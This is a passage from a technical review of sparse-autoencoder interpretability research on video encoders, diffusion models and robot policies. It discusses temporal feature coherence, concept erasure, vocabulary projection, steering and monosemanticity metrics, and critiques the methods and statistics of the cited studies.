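The choice of 64 active features may add to the flicker. Dokme and Vishwanath took this number from work on language-model SAEs and kept it fixed throughout. But Joseph, Suresh and colleagues reported in *Prisma* that good vision SAEs can use many more active features per token than text SAEs.

One plausible reason is that a word often has a few dominant properties, while a patch has colour, texture, edges, lighting and depth, and is also part of an object. If describing a patch takes 200 features and the rule allows 64, many useful features will score near the cut-off, and small changes will keep altering which ones are selected. The standard SAE on DINOv2 explains only 45% of the variance in patch activations, which fits this explanation. Repeating the study with several values of $k$ would test it.

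*Prisma* also found that replacing a vision model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction sometimes lowers the model's loss. Normally the replacement does damage, as in Bushnaq's estimate for language models. A common score for this damage sets the loss with the original activations at 100% and the loss with the activations deleted at 0%. If the original loss is 2.0, deletion raises it to 6.0 and the reconstruction gives 1.9, the score is

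$$\frac{6.0 - 1.9}{6.0 - 2.0} = 102.5\%$$

An SAE might score above 100% by leaving out noise that hurts the model's predictions. That could be useful in practice, but it means the SAE has changed something that affects the output, so a score above 100% doesn't show that its description is especially faithful. Dokme and Vishwanath found a similar result. When they matched clips to written action descriptions, the correct match came first slightly more often with reconstructed DINOv2 activations (5.4%) than with the originals (4.6%).

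### Training features to persist

To make features steadier, Dokme and Vishwanath adapted a method that Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues developed for text, which rewards an SAE for using similar features on neighbouring tokens. For each patch, the video version treats the same position in the next frame as a match and all other patches in the batch as non-matches. The added loss is

$$L_\text{temp} = -\log \frac{e^{s_+/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\eta}}$$

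averaged over patches. Here $s_+$ is the cosine similarity between the patch's feature strengths and those of its match, the sum runs over the match and all the non-matches, and $\eta$ is a temperature that controls how sharply the loss separates them. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a single non-match, similarities of 0.8 for the match and 0.2 for the non-match give a loss of 0.002. If both similarities are 0.5, the loss is 0.69. The non-matches are necessary because the SAE could otherwise satisfy the loss by using the same features everywhere.

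Dokme and Vishwanath tested this temporal loss and two variants. The "separate" variant adds a second loss for horizontally adjacent patches within a frame. The "raster" variant pairs each patch with the next in row-by-row order, so only one pair per frame crosses into the following frame.

They also combined these losses with Matryoshka grouping. The first 1,228 features, a fifth of the dictionary, are trained to reconstruct each activation without the other 4,916, while the full dictionary is trained to reconstruct it too. This should push broad, useful features into the small group and fine detail into the rest. A classifier given only the small group identifies the action in 19.6% of clips, close to the score for the full dictionary.

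The table gives results for DINOv2 on Something-Something v2. Accuracy is how often a linear classifier picks the correct action template out of 174. Each SAE variant uses the settings that Dokme and Vishwanath chose from 29 combinations.

| Features | Variance explained | Autocorrelation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Standard SAE | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1% |
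| Temporal | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| Separate | 0.318 | 0.290 | 20.2% |
| Raster | 0.418 | 0.306 | 18.3% |
| Temporal with Matryoshka | 0.334 | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| Same, tuned for coherence | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0% |

The SAE can use only 64 features per patch, so keeping one from the previous frame when another would now fit better makes its reconstruction worse. Dokme and Vishwanath describe the weight on the contrastive loss as controlling the trade-off between coherence and reconstruction. At the most coherent setting, features are steadier than DINOv2's raw activations, but the SAE leaves 72% of the variance unexplained.

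The temporal loss alone recovers only about a seventh of the lost coherence. The gains are larger with Matryoshka grouping, but the SAEs that use it also select features differently. They keep the largest feature strengths across a whole batch, so a complicated patch can have more than 64 active features and a plain one can have fewer. This loosens the rule that Dokme and Vishwanath blame for the flicker, and their comparison doesn't separate the effect of this change from that of the grouping.

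Raster has almost no pairs that cross frames, yet its features are slightly steadier than the temporal variant's and it reconstructs much better. Encouraging neighbouring patches to share features may therefore help as much as matching frames.

Smoothing the features after training, by averaging each one's strength with its past values, cut classification accuracy to 7–8%. Autocorrelation, the measure of coherence, was 0.280 or 0.210 depending on the smoothing setting. These values are hard to explain, because a moving average should make a series much smoother. The heavier setting gives an autocorrelation of about 0.7 even on a long series of pure noise. The comparison is therefore poor evidence about coherence, though it is good evidence that smoothing hurts classification.

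### What the gain in classification shows

The Separate variant with a larger weight on its losses had the best accuracy, 21.3%, which is 3.9 percentage points above raw DINOv2 activations. The standard SAE was 1.7 points above raw activations.

Accuracy can improve without the dictionary containing meaningful features. Dokme and Vishwanath trained a control SAE whose decoder stayed at random values. It explained 58% of the variance in activations averaged over a clip, compared with 91% for a fully trained SAE, but it classified actions about as well, with 19.6% accuracy against 19.7%. The learned dictionary therefore passes the control test that Korznikov and colleagues' work on text SAEs calls for on reconstruction, but not on classification. The variant that reached 21.3% has no random-decoder version to compare it with.

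The classifier also receives 6,144 numbers from an SAE but 768 from DINOv2. In the test that matches clips to descriptions, the correct match came first 4.6% of the time with raw DINOv2 activations and 13.0% with SAE features. When Dokme and Vishwanath turned the features back into 768 numbers, the rate fell to 5.4%. For VideoMAE, the three rates were 13.4%, 25.6% and 15.2%. Most of the gain therefore depends on the wide, sparse format.

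But width alone may not be enough. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) found that on still images, SAEs trained without a sparsity penalty gave about the same accuracy as raw embeddings. With the penalty, accuracy for DINOv2 rose from 83.2% to 83.8% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and from 58.2% to 61.8% on deliberately difficult ones, but fell from 75.2% to 66.3% on paintings, cartoons and other artistic images. They also found that the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction follows the same trend as in language models.

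Results on video also vary with the dataset. On Kinetics-400, the standard SAE lowers DINOv2's accuracy from 33.3% to 28.3%, and temporal training raises it only to 30.5%. On Something-Something v2, temporal training cuts accuracy at layer 7 of DINOv2 from 11.3% to 2.4%. For VideoMAE on the same dataset, an SAE raises accuracy from 29.2% to 32.4%, but contrastive training adds almost nothing.

Dokme and Vishwanath then tested how much the classifier relies on individual features. They zeroed the ten features with the largest classifier weights and left the classifier unchanged. With the temporal SAE, accuracy fell from 20.2% to 10.9%, while zeroing ten random features left it at 20.4%. The same test on the standard SAE lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. They conclude that temporal training concentrates the information in a few "anchor" features that stay active across frames.

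This is harder to interpret when more features are removed, because accuracy is 10.9% without the top ten but recovers to 16.1% without the top hundred. Some of the hundred evidently balance one another in the classifier, so removing only the first few distorts its scores. Random features are also a weak control, because most are inactive on any given patch. The controls could instead be matched in frequency and strength, as Hoang and colleagues did. The experiment also tests an added classifier, not DINOv2's own computation.

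The features correspond only loosely to actions. For each feature, Dokme and Vishwanath took the eight clips that activate it most and counted how many share the most common template. The average over the top 50 features is 1.36 for the standard SAE and 1.74 for Raster, where the lowest possible value is 1. Their score for the consistency of a feature's meaning also needs careful interpretation, because VideoMAE scores higher than DINOv2 only when similarity is measured with each model's own activations.

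### Should a feature stay when the object moves?

The temporal loss compares the same patch position in successive frames. That comparison is right for a cup standing on a table. But if a hand carries the cup from one patch to the next, a good cup feature should switch off in the first patch and on in the second, and the loss penalises both changes.

The autocorrelation score has the same problem. If an object one patch wide moves one patch per frame, a feature that tracks it perfectly is active at each position on its path for only one frame in 16. For a position the object reaches mid-clip, the formula above gives an autocorrelation of −0.07. Low coherence can therefore result from moving objects as well as from flickering features.

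Dokme and Vishwanath acknowledge the limitation, noting that the cameras in Something-Something v2 rarely move, so most of the background stays in place. They suspect that camera movement explains the smaller benefit on Kinetics-400. The loss could also reward features that only mark position. A feature for "upper left corner" never changes from frame to frame and differs from the features of other patches, so it satisfies the loss perfectly without describing the scene.

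One remedy is to pair patches by optical flow, an estimate of where each point in a frame moves next. Dokme and Vishwanath decided against it because it would add information from outside the encoder. Some video models avoid the problem by giving each object its own vector, called a slot, instead of describing the scene patch by patch. According to *Causal-JEPA* (2026), these models must also keep each slot attached to the same object over time, usually by computing a frame's slots from the previous frame's. An SAE feature is less specific than a slot. It can stand for cups in general, so two cups in one scene may activate it in two places.

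To separate flicker from movement, a researcher could also take the feature's highest strength over all patches in each frame and compute the autocorrelation of that value over time. For a feature that detects a cup, the autocorrelation would stay high while the cup moves around and drop if the feature stopped responding to it. This wouldn't require flow estimates. Features for motion need a different standard, because a feature for "moving left" should switch off when the object stops.

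Temporal SAEs have also reached robot policies. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* includes some for X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T.

### Denoising steps as a second time axis

In diffusion models, the denoising steps form a second time axis. Researchers have trained a separate SAE for each step, trained an SAE on one step and applied it to all the others, or trained a single SAE for all steps whose encoder also receives the step number.

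Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, wanted one set of features that covers the whole denoising process and shows when each change occurs. They worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which turns text into still images. They took activations at six points in its 50 denoising steps, joined them into one long vector for each of 64 positions, and trained an SAE with 3,840 features on these vectors.

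Joining the raw activations works poorly because most of their content carries over from one point to the next. Yeung and colleagues therefore fit a linear prediction of each activation from the previous one and keep only the remainder:

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Suppose a cat's ear appears at the third of the six points with strength 1, then fades by a tenth at each later point. The raw values are 0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. If the linear prediction for each point is 0.9 times the previous value, the remainders after subtracting it are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0. A single feature active only at the third point can describe the ear's arrival, and the linear prediction accounts for the fading.

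With this method, 64% of features have at least three fifths of their effect on a single transition between points, compared with 4% for raw activations. The gap narrows to 59% versus 37% when Yeung and colleagues measure the effect by differences between successive points, without the fitted prediction.

They then tested the timing by changing the prompt during generation, for example from "cat" to "tiger", at one of four points. They took the five features whose strengths changed most and inferred when the switch happened from when those features act. This gave the right answer in 60% of 1,160 cases. The SAE on raw activations was right in 25%, the rate expected by chance. When they used the second prompt from the start, the method correctly assigned 260 of 290 images to the first transition.

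The new SAE again reconstructs the raw activations less well than the ordinary one, explaining 47% of their variance against 58%. It explains more of the variance in the unpredictable remainders, 31% against 18%. When a classifier uses all the features, training a separate SAE for each point locates the switch more accurately than the new SAE does (63% against 45%), but separate SAEs can't be used to follow one feature through the process.

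The method also worked on a diffusion transformer that generates images of a given class. With five features, it identified when the class was switched in 62% of cases, compared with 54% for a shared dictionary that receives the step number and 33% for chance. Earlier switches alter the image more, so the overall size of the change helps reveal when the switch happened, and the method's lead disappears once the analysis ignores that size.

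Dokme and Vishwanath reward features for persisting, while Yeung and colleagues remove whatever persists so that features mark what is new. The second method could also apply to video frames, although movement complicates it. Predicting each position from its own past makes sense during denoising because an object stays in roughly the same place in the picture, but in video the object may have moved to another patch.

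### Removing a concept from generated video

Text-to-video models have both kinds of time. *EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE to stop two of these models, CogVideoX-5B and HunyuanVideo, from producing nudity or the faces of particular celebrities.

Their SAE replaces the usual matrix multiplication with convolutions, which combine each patch with its neighbours. One part of it represents the scene in general, and another represents the concepts to remove. The diffusion model's attention maps show roughly where each concept is, and they are used to train the second part to represent those areas. Unlike an ordinary SAE, this one needs the concepts to be specified in advance.

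Wang and colleagues say the design preserves the structure of video in space and time. However, the convolutions are two-dimensional and process each frame separately, so they join neighbouring patches but not successive frames. An added loss links the frames by penalising changes in the scene features between them. Adding this loss raised the similarity between edited and original HunyuanVideo clips from 47.4 to 65.7 on a 100-point scale.

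The top-k rule also differs, ranking each feature by its highest strength anywhere in the frame and keeping the top features at all positions. It therefore can't drop a feature in one patch and keep it in the next, which should reduce flicker within a frame. But it ranks features separately for each frame, so a feature can still disappear between frames.

On average, the features assigned to a celebrity have 76% of their activity on videos of that person, compared with 37% for a linear SAE. Training penalises activity on the wrong person, so this result shows that the supervision worked. It isn't evidence that convolutions find purer features by themselves.

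The removal experiment is more informative because it changes the video. HunyuanVideo produced nudity at a rate of 68.1% on the test prompts. Subtracting the selected features lowered this only to 51.3%. Wang and colleagues got it down to 7.1% by using the features as a map. At each denoising step, the features mark where the concept is, and inside that area the program steers the model towards its prediction for a harmless prompt:

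$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\text{pos} - s\,(\epsilon_\text{pos} - \epsilon_\text{neg}) \odot M$$

Here $\epsilon_\text{pos}$ and $\epsilon_\text{neg}$ are the model's noise predictions for the original and harmless prompts, $s$ is the steering strength, and the mask $M$ is 1 inside the marked area and 0 elsewhere. The features located the concept well, but editing them did little to remove it. Other parts of the network or later denoising steps may restore what the subtraction removes.

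Replacing the convolutional SAE with a linear one gave a final rate of 12.8%, and a convolutional SAE without the two-part design gave 9.1%. Convolutions therefore helped, although the linear version achieved most of the reduction.

### SAEs on V-JEPA and its predictor

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an SAE trained on the encoder or predictor of V-JEPA or V-JEPA 2. The *Prisma* toolkit supports V-JEPA and can train SAEs on the models it loads, so software isn't the obstacle. Joseph and colleagues probed only V-JEPA 2's encoder, so the predictor has been studied even less.

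*Probing the Latent World* (2026) instead converts V-JEPA 2's internal vectors into discrete symbols. These models have no pixel decoder. Researchers can still train an SAE on them, but it would be harder to see what a model predicts after a feature is changed.

The closest work on an image model of this type is *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026), which connects image encoders, including I-JEPA, to language models such as Gemma-2-2B. Kravets and colleagues train only the linear map between the two, partly so that SAEs made for the language model's text can reconstruct the image tokens. A patch showing a dog should then activate the text feature labelled "dog".

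With I-JEPA as the encoder and Gemma-2-2B as the language model, the patch that activates an object's feature most strongly lies inside the object's bounding box 70% of the time. The figure is 93% for DINOv2 and 20% for CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions. Kravets and colleagues suggest that I-JEPA's training spreads information between neighbouring patches. These results give some evidence about where I-JEPA keeps information about objects, but the features belong to the language model, so they would miss anything in I-JEPA that text features can't represent.

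For models that predict the future, the closest study is *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which covers robot policies that both choose actions and predict how the scene will change. Mai, Zhu and Do train top-k SAEs on these policies' activations for the current image, the predicted future and the action. One policy, VLA-JEPA, predicts the future only during training. Another, LingBot-VA, predicts the future and then derives an action from it.

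Mai and colleagues measure how long features last by computing how often a feature that is active now is still active $h$ steps later, averaged over several values of $h$. Each SAE input here is one vector per time step, so an object moving between patches doesn't complicate the measurement. But the measure doesn't correct for chance. A feature that is active at random in 90% of steps scores about 0.9, so it looks very stable.

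They report that features related to the future are clearest in LingBot-VA, while policies that drop prediction at run time compress this information. This seems reasonable as a description of what the activations contain. A classifier labelled the features after being trained on examples that people had sorted by hand, partly by how well each feature matched later activations and actions. To find out whether LingBot-VA uses a future feature to plan, researchers could change that feature and check whether both the imagined scene and the action change accordingly.

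## Naming what is found without words

A researcher can name a language model's feature from the words that activate it and the words it makes more likely. Both kinds of evidence supported the name of the apostrophe feature that Cunningham and colleagues found. In a video encoder, researchers can look at the clips that activate a feature, but the second kind of evidence has no direct equivalent because the encoder has no output vocabulary.

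### From a vector to a list of words

The second check is called vocabulary projection, or the logit lens when a researcher applies it to a whole activation. It reuses the model's last step, which compares a vector with every vocabulary entry. For a feature with direction $v$, the score of entry $j$ is

$$\ell_j = u_j^\top v$$

where $u_j$ is the vector the model uses for that entry at its output. The researcher sorts the scores and reads the top of the list. Suppose $v = (2, 1)$ and the vocabulary has three entries, "up" at (1, 1), "cup" at (0.2, 0.6) and "down" at (−1, 0.5). The scores are 3, 1 and −1.5, which the softmax turns into 87%, 12% and 1%, so the feature promotes "up".

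At the last layer this is nearly exact, because adding $v$ to the residual stream adds these scores to the logits, apart from some rescaling. At earlier layers it is a guess, since later layers still transform the vector. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) identifies the method's main limitation as its assumption that intermediate vectors use the same coordinates as the output vocabulary. A variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. Even so, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes vectors that change what a language model does although the projection doesn't reveal the task.

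The choice of reference list also matters. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) studied image patches inside 15 vision-language models, where a learned map feeds an image encoder's vectors into a language model. For each patch, it took the five best-matching words, and GPT-5 judged whether at least one fitted the image. By this criterion, vocabulary projection made 24% of patches interpretable. Comparing the same patches with vectors that the language model computes for words in about three million image captions raised the figure to 68%. The criterion is lenient, because a word counts even if it describes something elsewhere in the image. But GPT-5 applied it to both methods, so the 24% reflects the limits of vocabulary projection more than a lack of interpretable content in the patches.

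### Words inside a robot policy

VLAs inherit a vocabulary from the language model they are built on. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used it to name individual neurons in OpenVLA and π0. A feed-forward layer's output is a weighted sum,

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

in which $f_i(x)$ is the activity of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is a fixed "value vector" that the neuron adds to the residual stream. Häon and colleagues projected the value vectors onto the vocabulary and grouped those with similar top words into clusters such as "fast", "slow" and "up". To steer the robot, they set every neuron in a cluster to the same chosen activity. The method needs no SAE and no extra training data, which is scarce in robotics.

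π0's value vectors still promote groups of related words after training that rewards only movements. Häon and colleagues sampled ten value vectors per layer from π0 and from PaliGemma, the vision-language model it started from, and looked for a common pattern in at least four of the top 30 tokens. They found patterns at similar rates in both models. One vector in π0's 15th layer, for example, promotes "tough", "strength" and "strong". Action tokens appear among the top tokens in every layer and are most common in the last.

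The method therefore depends on the language backbone. V-JEPA 2's feed-forward layers also add value vectors to a residual stream, but the model has no vocabulary to compare them with. The same is true of π0.5's action expert, whose last layer produces movement values. Even in OpenVLA, the available names come from text. If robot training created a neuron for a grip that is about to slip, its top tokens might be a few arm movements or nothing recognisable.

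In simulation, Häon and colleagues steered OpenVLA on the ten tasks of LIBERO-Long, a benchmark of multi-step object handling, with ten rollouts per task. The robot's hand moved 27.73% further on average with "fast" clusters than with "slow" ones, though the effect ranged from slightly negative to large depending on the settings. Because the robot was steered in both cases, the comparison doesn't show whether "fast" sped it up or "slow" held it back. Steering "up" neurons in the second half of the network moved the hand by an average of 0.086 along the simulator's Y axis, compared with 0.007 for the first half. That axis isn't necessarily vertical.

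The physical tests used a UR5 arm and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens. Häon and colleagues fine-tuned it on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket at different heights, and separately on 120 demonstrations of putting a toy seal on a plate at different speeds. The instructions didn't mention height or speed. For each concept they then raised six value vectors, chosen by keyword.

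The "low" cluster produced the lowest paths over ten rollouts, and the "slow" cluster produced the smallest movements. Results for the "high" and "fast" clusters looked like those with no intervention. Six randomly chosen vectors also changed little, and adding the words to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its normal motion as high and fast.

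The evidence for "low" is stronger than the evidence for "slow". In the height test, the robot carried out the steered movements, so "low" passes the rollout test on this one task. In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unsteered movements, while the program calculated what the steered movement would have been at each step. Steering made these proposed movements smaller, but the test doesn't show that a steered robot would finish the task slowly. The name "slow" also fits only part of the cluster, because half of its vectors promote "safe" instead.

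### No vocabulary and no picture

V-JEPA 2's training gives the individual numbers in its vectors no fixed meaning. Reordering the 1,024 numbers in every vector the encoder produces, and adjusting the predictor to match, would leave the loss unchanged. A language model's residual stream can be reordered too, but its vocabulary vectors would have to change in the same way, so projecting onto them would still return the same words. *Predictive Closure* (2026) makes the related point that, in this family of models, the predictor adapts to whatever the encoder represents, because the encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target.

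Researchers can train a decoder afterwards to turn a model's vectors into pictures. Assran and colleagues trained one to turn the frozen encoder's vectors back into frames of robot video, then used it to view V-JEPA 2-AC's predicted rollouts with the gripper open and closed. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) does the same for LeWorldModel.

A decoder like this learns what robot scenes usually look like, so it can fill gaps in a prediction with ordinary content. If the decoded frame shows a cup, the cup may come from V-JEPA 2's vector or from the decoder's training. The problem gets worse when a researcher edits a feature, because the decoder was not trained on edited vectors. The decoder also works only at the layer it was trained on, while features may come from any layer. VideoMAE's own decoder avoids the first problem because it is part of the original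 model, but it also returns a picture that someone must put into words.

### Turning vectors into symbols

*Probing the Latent World* argues against attached decoders and language models for this reason, and replaces V-JEPA 2's vectors with symbols. A small network compresses each patch vector to 256 numbers and assigns it to the nearest of eight learned reference points. The method uses no labels or captions. The hope is that some symbols will stand for physical properties.

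The experiment used 48 videos of five actions, and only five of the eight symbols stayed in use. The same symbol was the most common for every action. It appeared for nearly all archery videos, about 90% of bowling videos and 70% of marching videos. The paper reports that these differences are highly significant, with $p \approx 0.0001$ for archery against bowling. It interprets the shared symbol as a sign that V-JEPA 2 represents what all the actions have in common.

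However, each action has at most ten videos, and the difference between archery and bowling is a single video. An exact test on ten videos per group gives $p = 1$ for that difference and $p = 0.21$ for archery against marching, where three videos differ. The published value for bowling is what a standard test gives if each video is counted 16 times, and the paper acknowledges that its tests treat related observations from one video as independent. It also acknowledges that archery and bowling differ in their settings as well as in grip, the property this pair was meant to isolate.

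A larger study could fix the statistics, but the method would still divide the vectors into groups even if they vary smoothly, as headings do. The paper also argues that any structure must come from V-JEPA 2's training because the encoder is frozen, but a frozen, untrained encoder would also turn different-looking scenes into different vectors. The paper's control doesn't test this possibility because it passes random noise through the trained system. Someone would also have to watch the clips to name even a reliable symbol.

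### Borrowing a language model's dictionary

Kravets and colleagues got names from a language model's SAE, whose features already have text labels in Neuronpedia, a public database. They added the SAE's reconstruction error on the image tokens, averaged over several layers, to the usual loss for captions and answers. To check the names, they took the three most active features at each layer and had a language model decide whether at least one label described something in the image. For DINOv2 with Gemma-2-2B, such matches were on average three times as common with the extra loss as without it.

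They also tested the names by intervention. In 100 photographs, they subtracted an object's text feature from the patches that show it, or added another object's text feature. A language model then scored the new description from 0 to 2, where 2 means the object changed and no false details appeared.

| Image encoder | Remove, without SAE loss | Remove, with it | Replace, without SAE loss | Replace, with it |
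|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

For DINOv2, this is good evidence that the text labels describe how the language model uses the image tokens. For I-JEPA, the closest of the three to V-JEPA 2, the gain is small and most removals still fail.

A name obtained this way describes a token after the map has translated it. The map learns from captions and questions, each of which mentions only a few attributes of a clip. Kim and colleagues give this as the reason their language model did not use V-JEPA's speed information. If a video version of Kravets and colleagues' method never activated a "fast" feature, the encoder might not encode speed, or the map might have learned to discard it.

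### Asking people to look at clips

Most studies of vision SAEs name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Dokme and Vishwanath show a DINOv2 feature that responds to flat surfaces during many different actions, and another that responds to clips labelled "Pushing [something] off the table", mostly at the pushing hand. The second could stand for a hand, a hand near an edge or the act of pushing. DINOv2 processes each frame separately, so the feature can't respond to movement, but a VideoMAE feature that responded to the same clips might.

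A better test is to have people predict what will activate a unit. In a procedure that *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) attributes to Borowski and colleagues, participants see images that activate a unit strongly and weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. A video version could include the same clip frozen or played backwards. If people expect a "pushing" feature to respond less to the frozen clip and it doesn't, the name is wrong.

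Such tests are slow, and an SAE can have thousands of features. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, therefore proposed an automatic score for monosemanticity, the property of responding to a single concept. A separate image encoder turns every test image into a vector, and the score is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both activate the feature:

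$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \ne m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \ne m} a_n a_m}$$

$a_n$ is the feature's strength on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of the two image vectors. The preprint's formula divides by the number of pairs, which would give any sparse feature a score near zero, so the published scores presumably divide by the sum of the weights instead. For example, if three images have strengths 1, 1 and 0.5, the first two have a similarity of 0.9, and the third has a similarity of 0.3 to each, the score is (0.9 + 0.15 + 0.15)/2 = 0.6.

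Pach and colleagues compared the score with human judgments. They showed 71 participants the top 16 images for each of two units and asked which set's images looked more alike and more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score in 79% of 1,000 questions. Agreement was 93.5% when the two units' scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 55.7%, little better than chance, when they differed by less than 0.1.

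### The same features, two scores

Pach and colleagues scored CLIP's features using DINOv2 as the judge. Dokme and Vishwanath adapted the score to video but used each encoder to score its own features. VideoMAE's features scored about 0.97 and DINOv2's about 0.36. When they used CLIP to score the same features, both encoders got about 0.68, so the earlier gap isn't good evidence that training on video produces cleaner features.

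The gap can arise without any difference in the features. Suppose every clip's vector is the sum of a part shared by all clips and an individual part unrelated to it or to any other clip's. The similarity of two randomly chosen clips is then

$$s = \frac{\lVert \text{shared} \rVert^2}{\lVert \text{shared} \rVert^2 + \lVert \text{individual} \rVert^2}$$

If the shared part is 5.7 times as long as the individual part, this is 0.97. A feature that switched on at random would get the same score as VideoMAE's features.

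Dokme and Vishwanath's comparison doesn't include a baseline, the average similarity of random clips, so it is unclear how much of the 0.97 random clips would also show. But VideoMAE's six SAE variants all score between 0.969 and 0.974, although they were trained with different losses. Such close scores would be expected if they mostly reflected VideoMAE's vectors rather than what each SAE learned. In Pach and colleagues' study, the baseline seems to have been close to zero, since the best of CLIP's original neurons scored only 0.01. The best features of an equally wide SAE scored 0.57 to 0.86.

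The CLIP result has the same weakness. Dokme and Vishwanath say in their abstract that both encoders produce equally monosemantic features, but all twelve scores lie between 0.668 and 0.683, and CLIP may score two random clips of hands at tables about that high. They are more careful in their discussion, where they say that CLIP isn't a neutral judge and that the gap depends on the choice of judge. That conclusion holds, but the scores don't establish that either encoder's features are monosemantic or that the two sets are equally so.

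A simple correction would subtract the average similarity of random clips, $\bar{s}$, and rescale:

$$\text{MS}' = \frac{\text{MS} - \bar{s}}{1 - \bar{s}}$$

If $\bar{s}$ were 0.66 under CLIP, a score of 0.68 would become 0.06. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) goes further and removes the outside judge. Its score uses only whether each SAE feature is on or off, and measures how coherent the inputs that activate the feature are. On still images, the score depends less on the encoder's geometry, but it doesn't measure whether a person would recognise what the inputs share.

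Using a different encoder as the judge doesn't solve the problem for video. CLIP, for example, learned from captioned still images, so it is a poor judge of the features that distinguish a video model from an image model. It would give a high score to a feature for wooden tables but a low score to one for all leftward motion, because it would rate clips of a car, a hand and a ball moving left as dissimilar. There is also no agreed practice. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) deliberately judges each encoder's features with that same encoder, which is how it got the 0.97.

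Researchers who claim that a video feature is interpretable should therefore report the judge and the score for random clips, and they shouldn't compare encoders that were each used to judge their own features. A high score shows that the clips are alike, but not what they have in common. Researchers should be able to use a feature's name to predict something, such as which new clips will activate the feature or what will happen when they strengthen it. Even a clear list of the words a vector promotes isn't enough for this. In Häon and colleagues' robot, the vectors in the "high" cluster promote "high" in several languages, while one in the "low" cluster promotes "low" and "high" almost equally, yet only the "low" cluster changed the height of the arm.

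## Sparse autoencoders in robot policies: skill or memory

Each activation in a robot policy comes from a specific moment in a task attempt, so researchers can check a feature's label against what the robot was doing at that moment. A grasping feature should activate whenever the gripper closes on an object, regardless of what the object is or where the table is. If it activates only with one bowl in one kitchen, the policy may have memorized that kitchen rather than learned how to grasp.

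In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) judge features by whole robot episodes instead of sentences. They call a feature interpretable if the times it is active consistently match a recognisable event or visual state, both within an episode and across episodes.

This definition covers more than skills. For example, a feature that stays active throughout every episode with a certain drawer counts as interpretable, because a person can recognise the drawer. Swann and colleagues therefore distinguish general features, which respond to the same kind of event in varied episodes, from memorized features, which are tied to one episode, one scene or a narrow version of a task.

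### Sorting the features of π0.5 and OpenVLA

Swann and colleagues studied two versions of π0.5, one fine-tuned on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and the other on DROID, a large collection of demonstrations on real robots. Their LIBERO data has 1,693 episodes of 40 tasks in only about 20 visual settings. Their DROID sample has 2,000 episodes with 1,545 different instructions.

The researchers trained top-k SAEs on four layers of π0.5's vision-language backbone, four layers of its action expert and five layers of OpenVLA. At each time step, they averaged the activations of all the tokens, most of which were image patches, into one vector. Storing activations for every token would have taken about 3.5 terabytes for a single layer on the DROID sample.

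The dictionaries are small compared with those of text SAEs, which usually have several times more entries than the activation has dimensions. The backbone's SAEs have 2,048 entries, the same as the number of dimensions in its activations, and up to 100 can be active at once. OpenVLA's dictionary has half as many entries as its activation has dimensions. Larger dictionaries mostly added entries that never became active, and the features were no easier to interpret.

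Swann and colleagues checked by hand whether they could interpret 20 random features from each of six dictionaries. They could interpret 95 of the 120, or 79%. They did not do the same for a random dictionary, so it is unclear how often people would find a pattern in any feature's top episodes.

Sorting thousands of features into general and memorized by hand would take too long, so they computed four statistics for each feature. For each dataset, they labelled 15 general and 15 memorized features from one layer and fitted a logistic regression:

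$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j m_j\Big)$$

Here $m_j$ are the four statistics, $\beta_j$ are their weights, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. The constant $\beta_0$ is −4.20 for LIBERO and −1.78 for DROID.

| Statistic | What it measures | Weight, LIBERO | Weight, DROID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset count | How often the feature switches on in an episode where it is active | 1.89 | 0.74 |
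| Episode coverage | Share of all episodes in which it is active at least once | 1.80 | 2.36 |
| Peak strength | Its highest strength in an episode, averaged over episodes where it is active | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Relative run length | Average length of one activation, as a share of the episode | −0.36 | −1.04 |

At layer 5 of the backbone, the regression classified 32 of 2,044 active features as general for LIBERO and 104 of 2,046 for DROID. It classified the rest, 98.4% and 94.9% respectively, as memorized. At layer 8 of OpenVLA, it classified 8 of 1,775 features as general. Swann and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on small robot datasets favours memorization and that larger, more varied datasets produce more general features.

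### What two general features do

Features F128 and F1902, both from layer 5 of the LIBERO model, are active in more than 99% of episodes. F128 activates when the robot's hand is above an object it is about to grasp, and gets stronger as the object moves towards the centre of the wrist camera's view. F1902 is active while the robot carries an object, and gets stronger as the object nears its destination.

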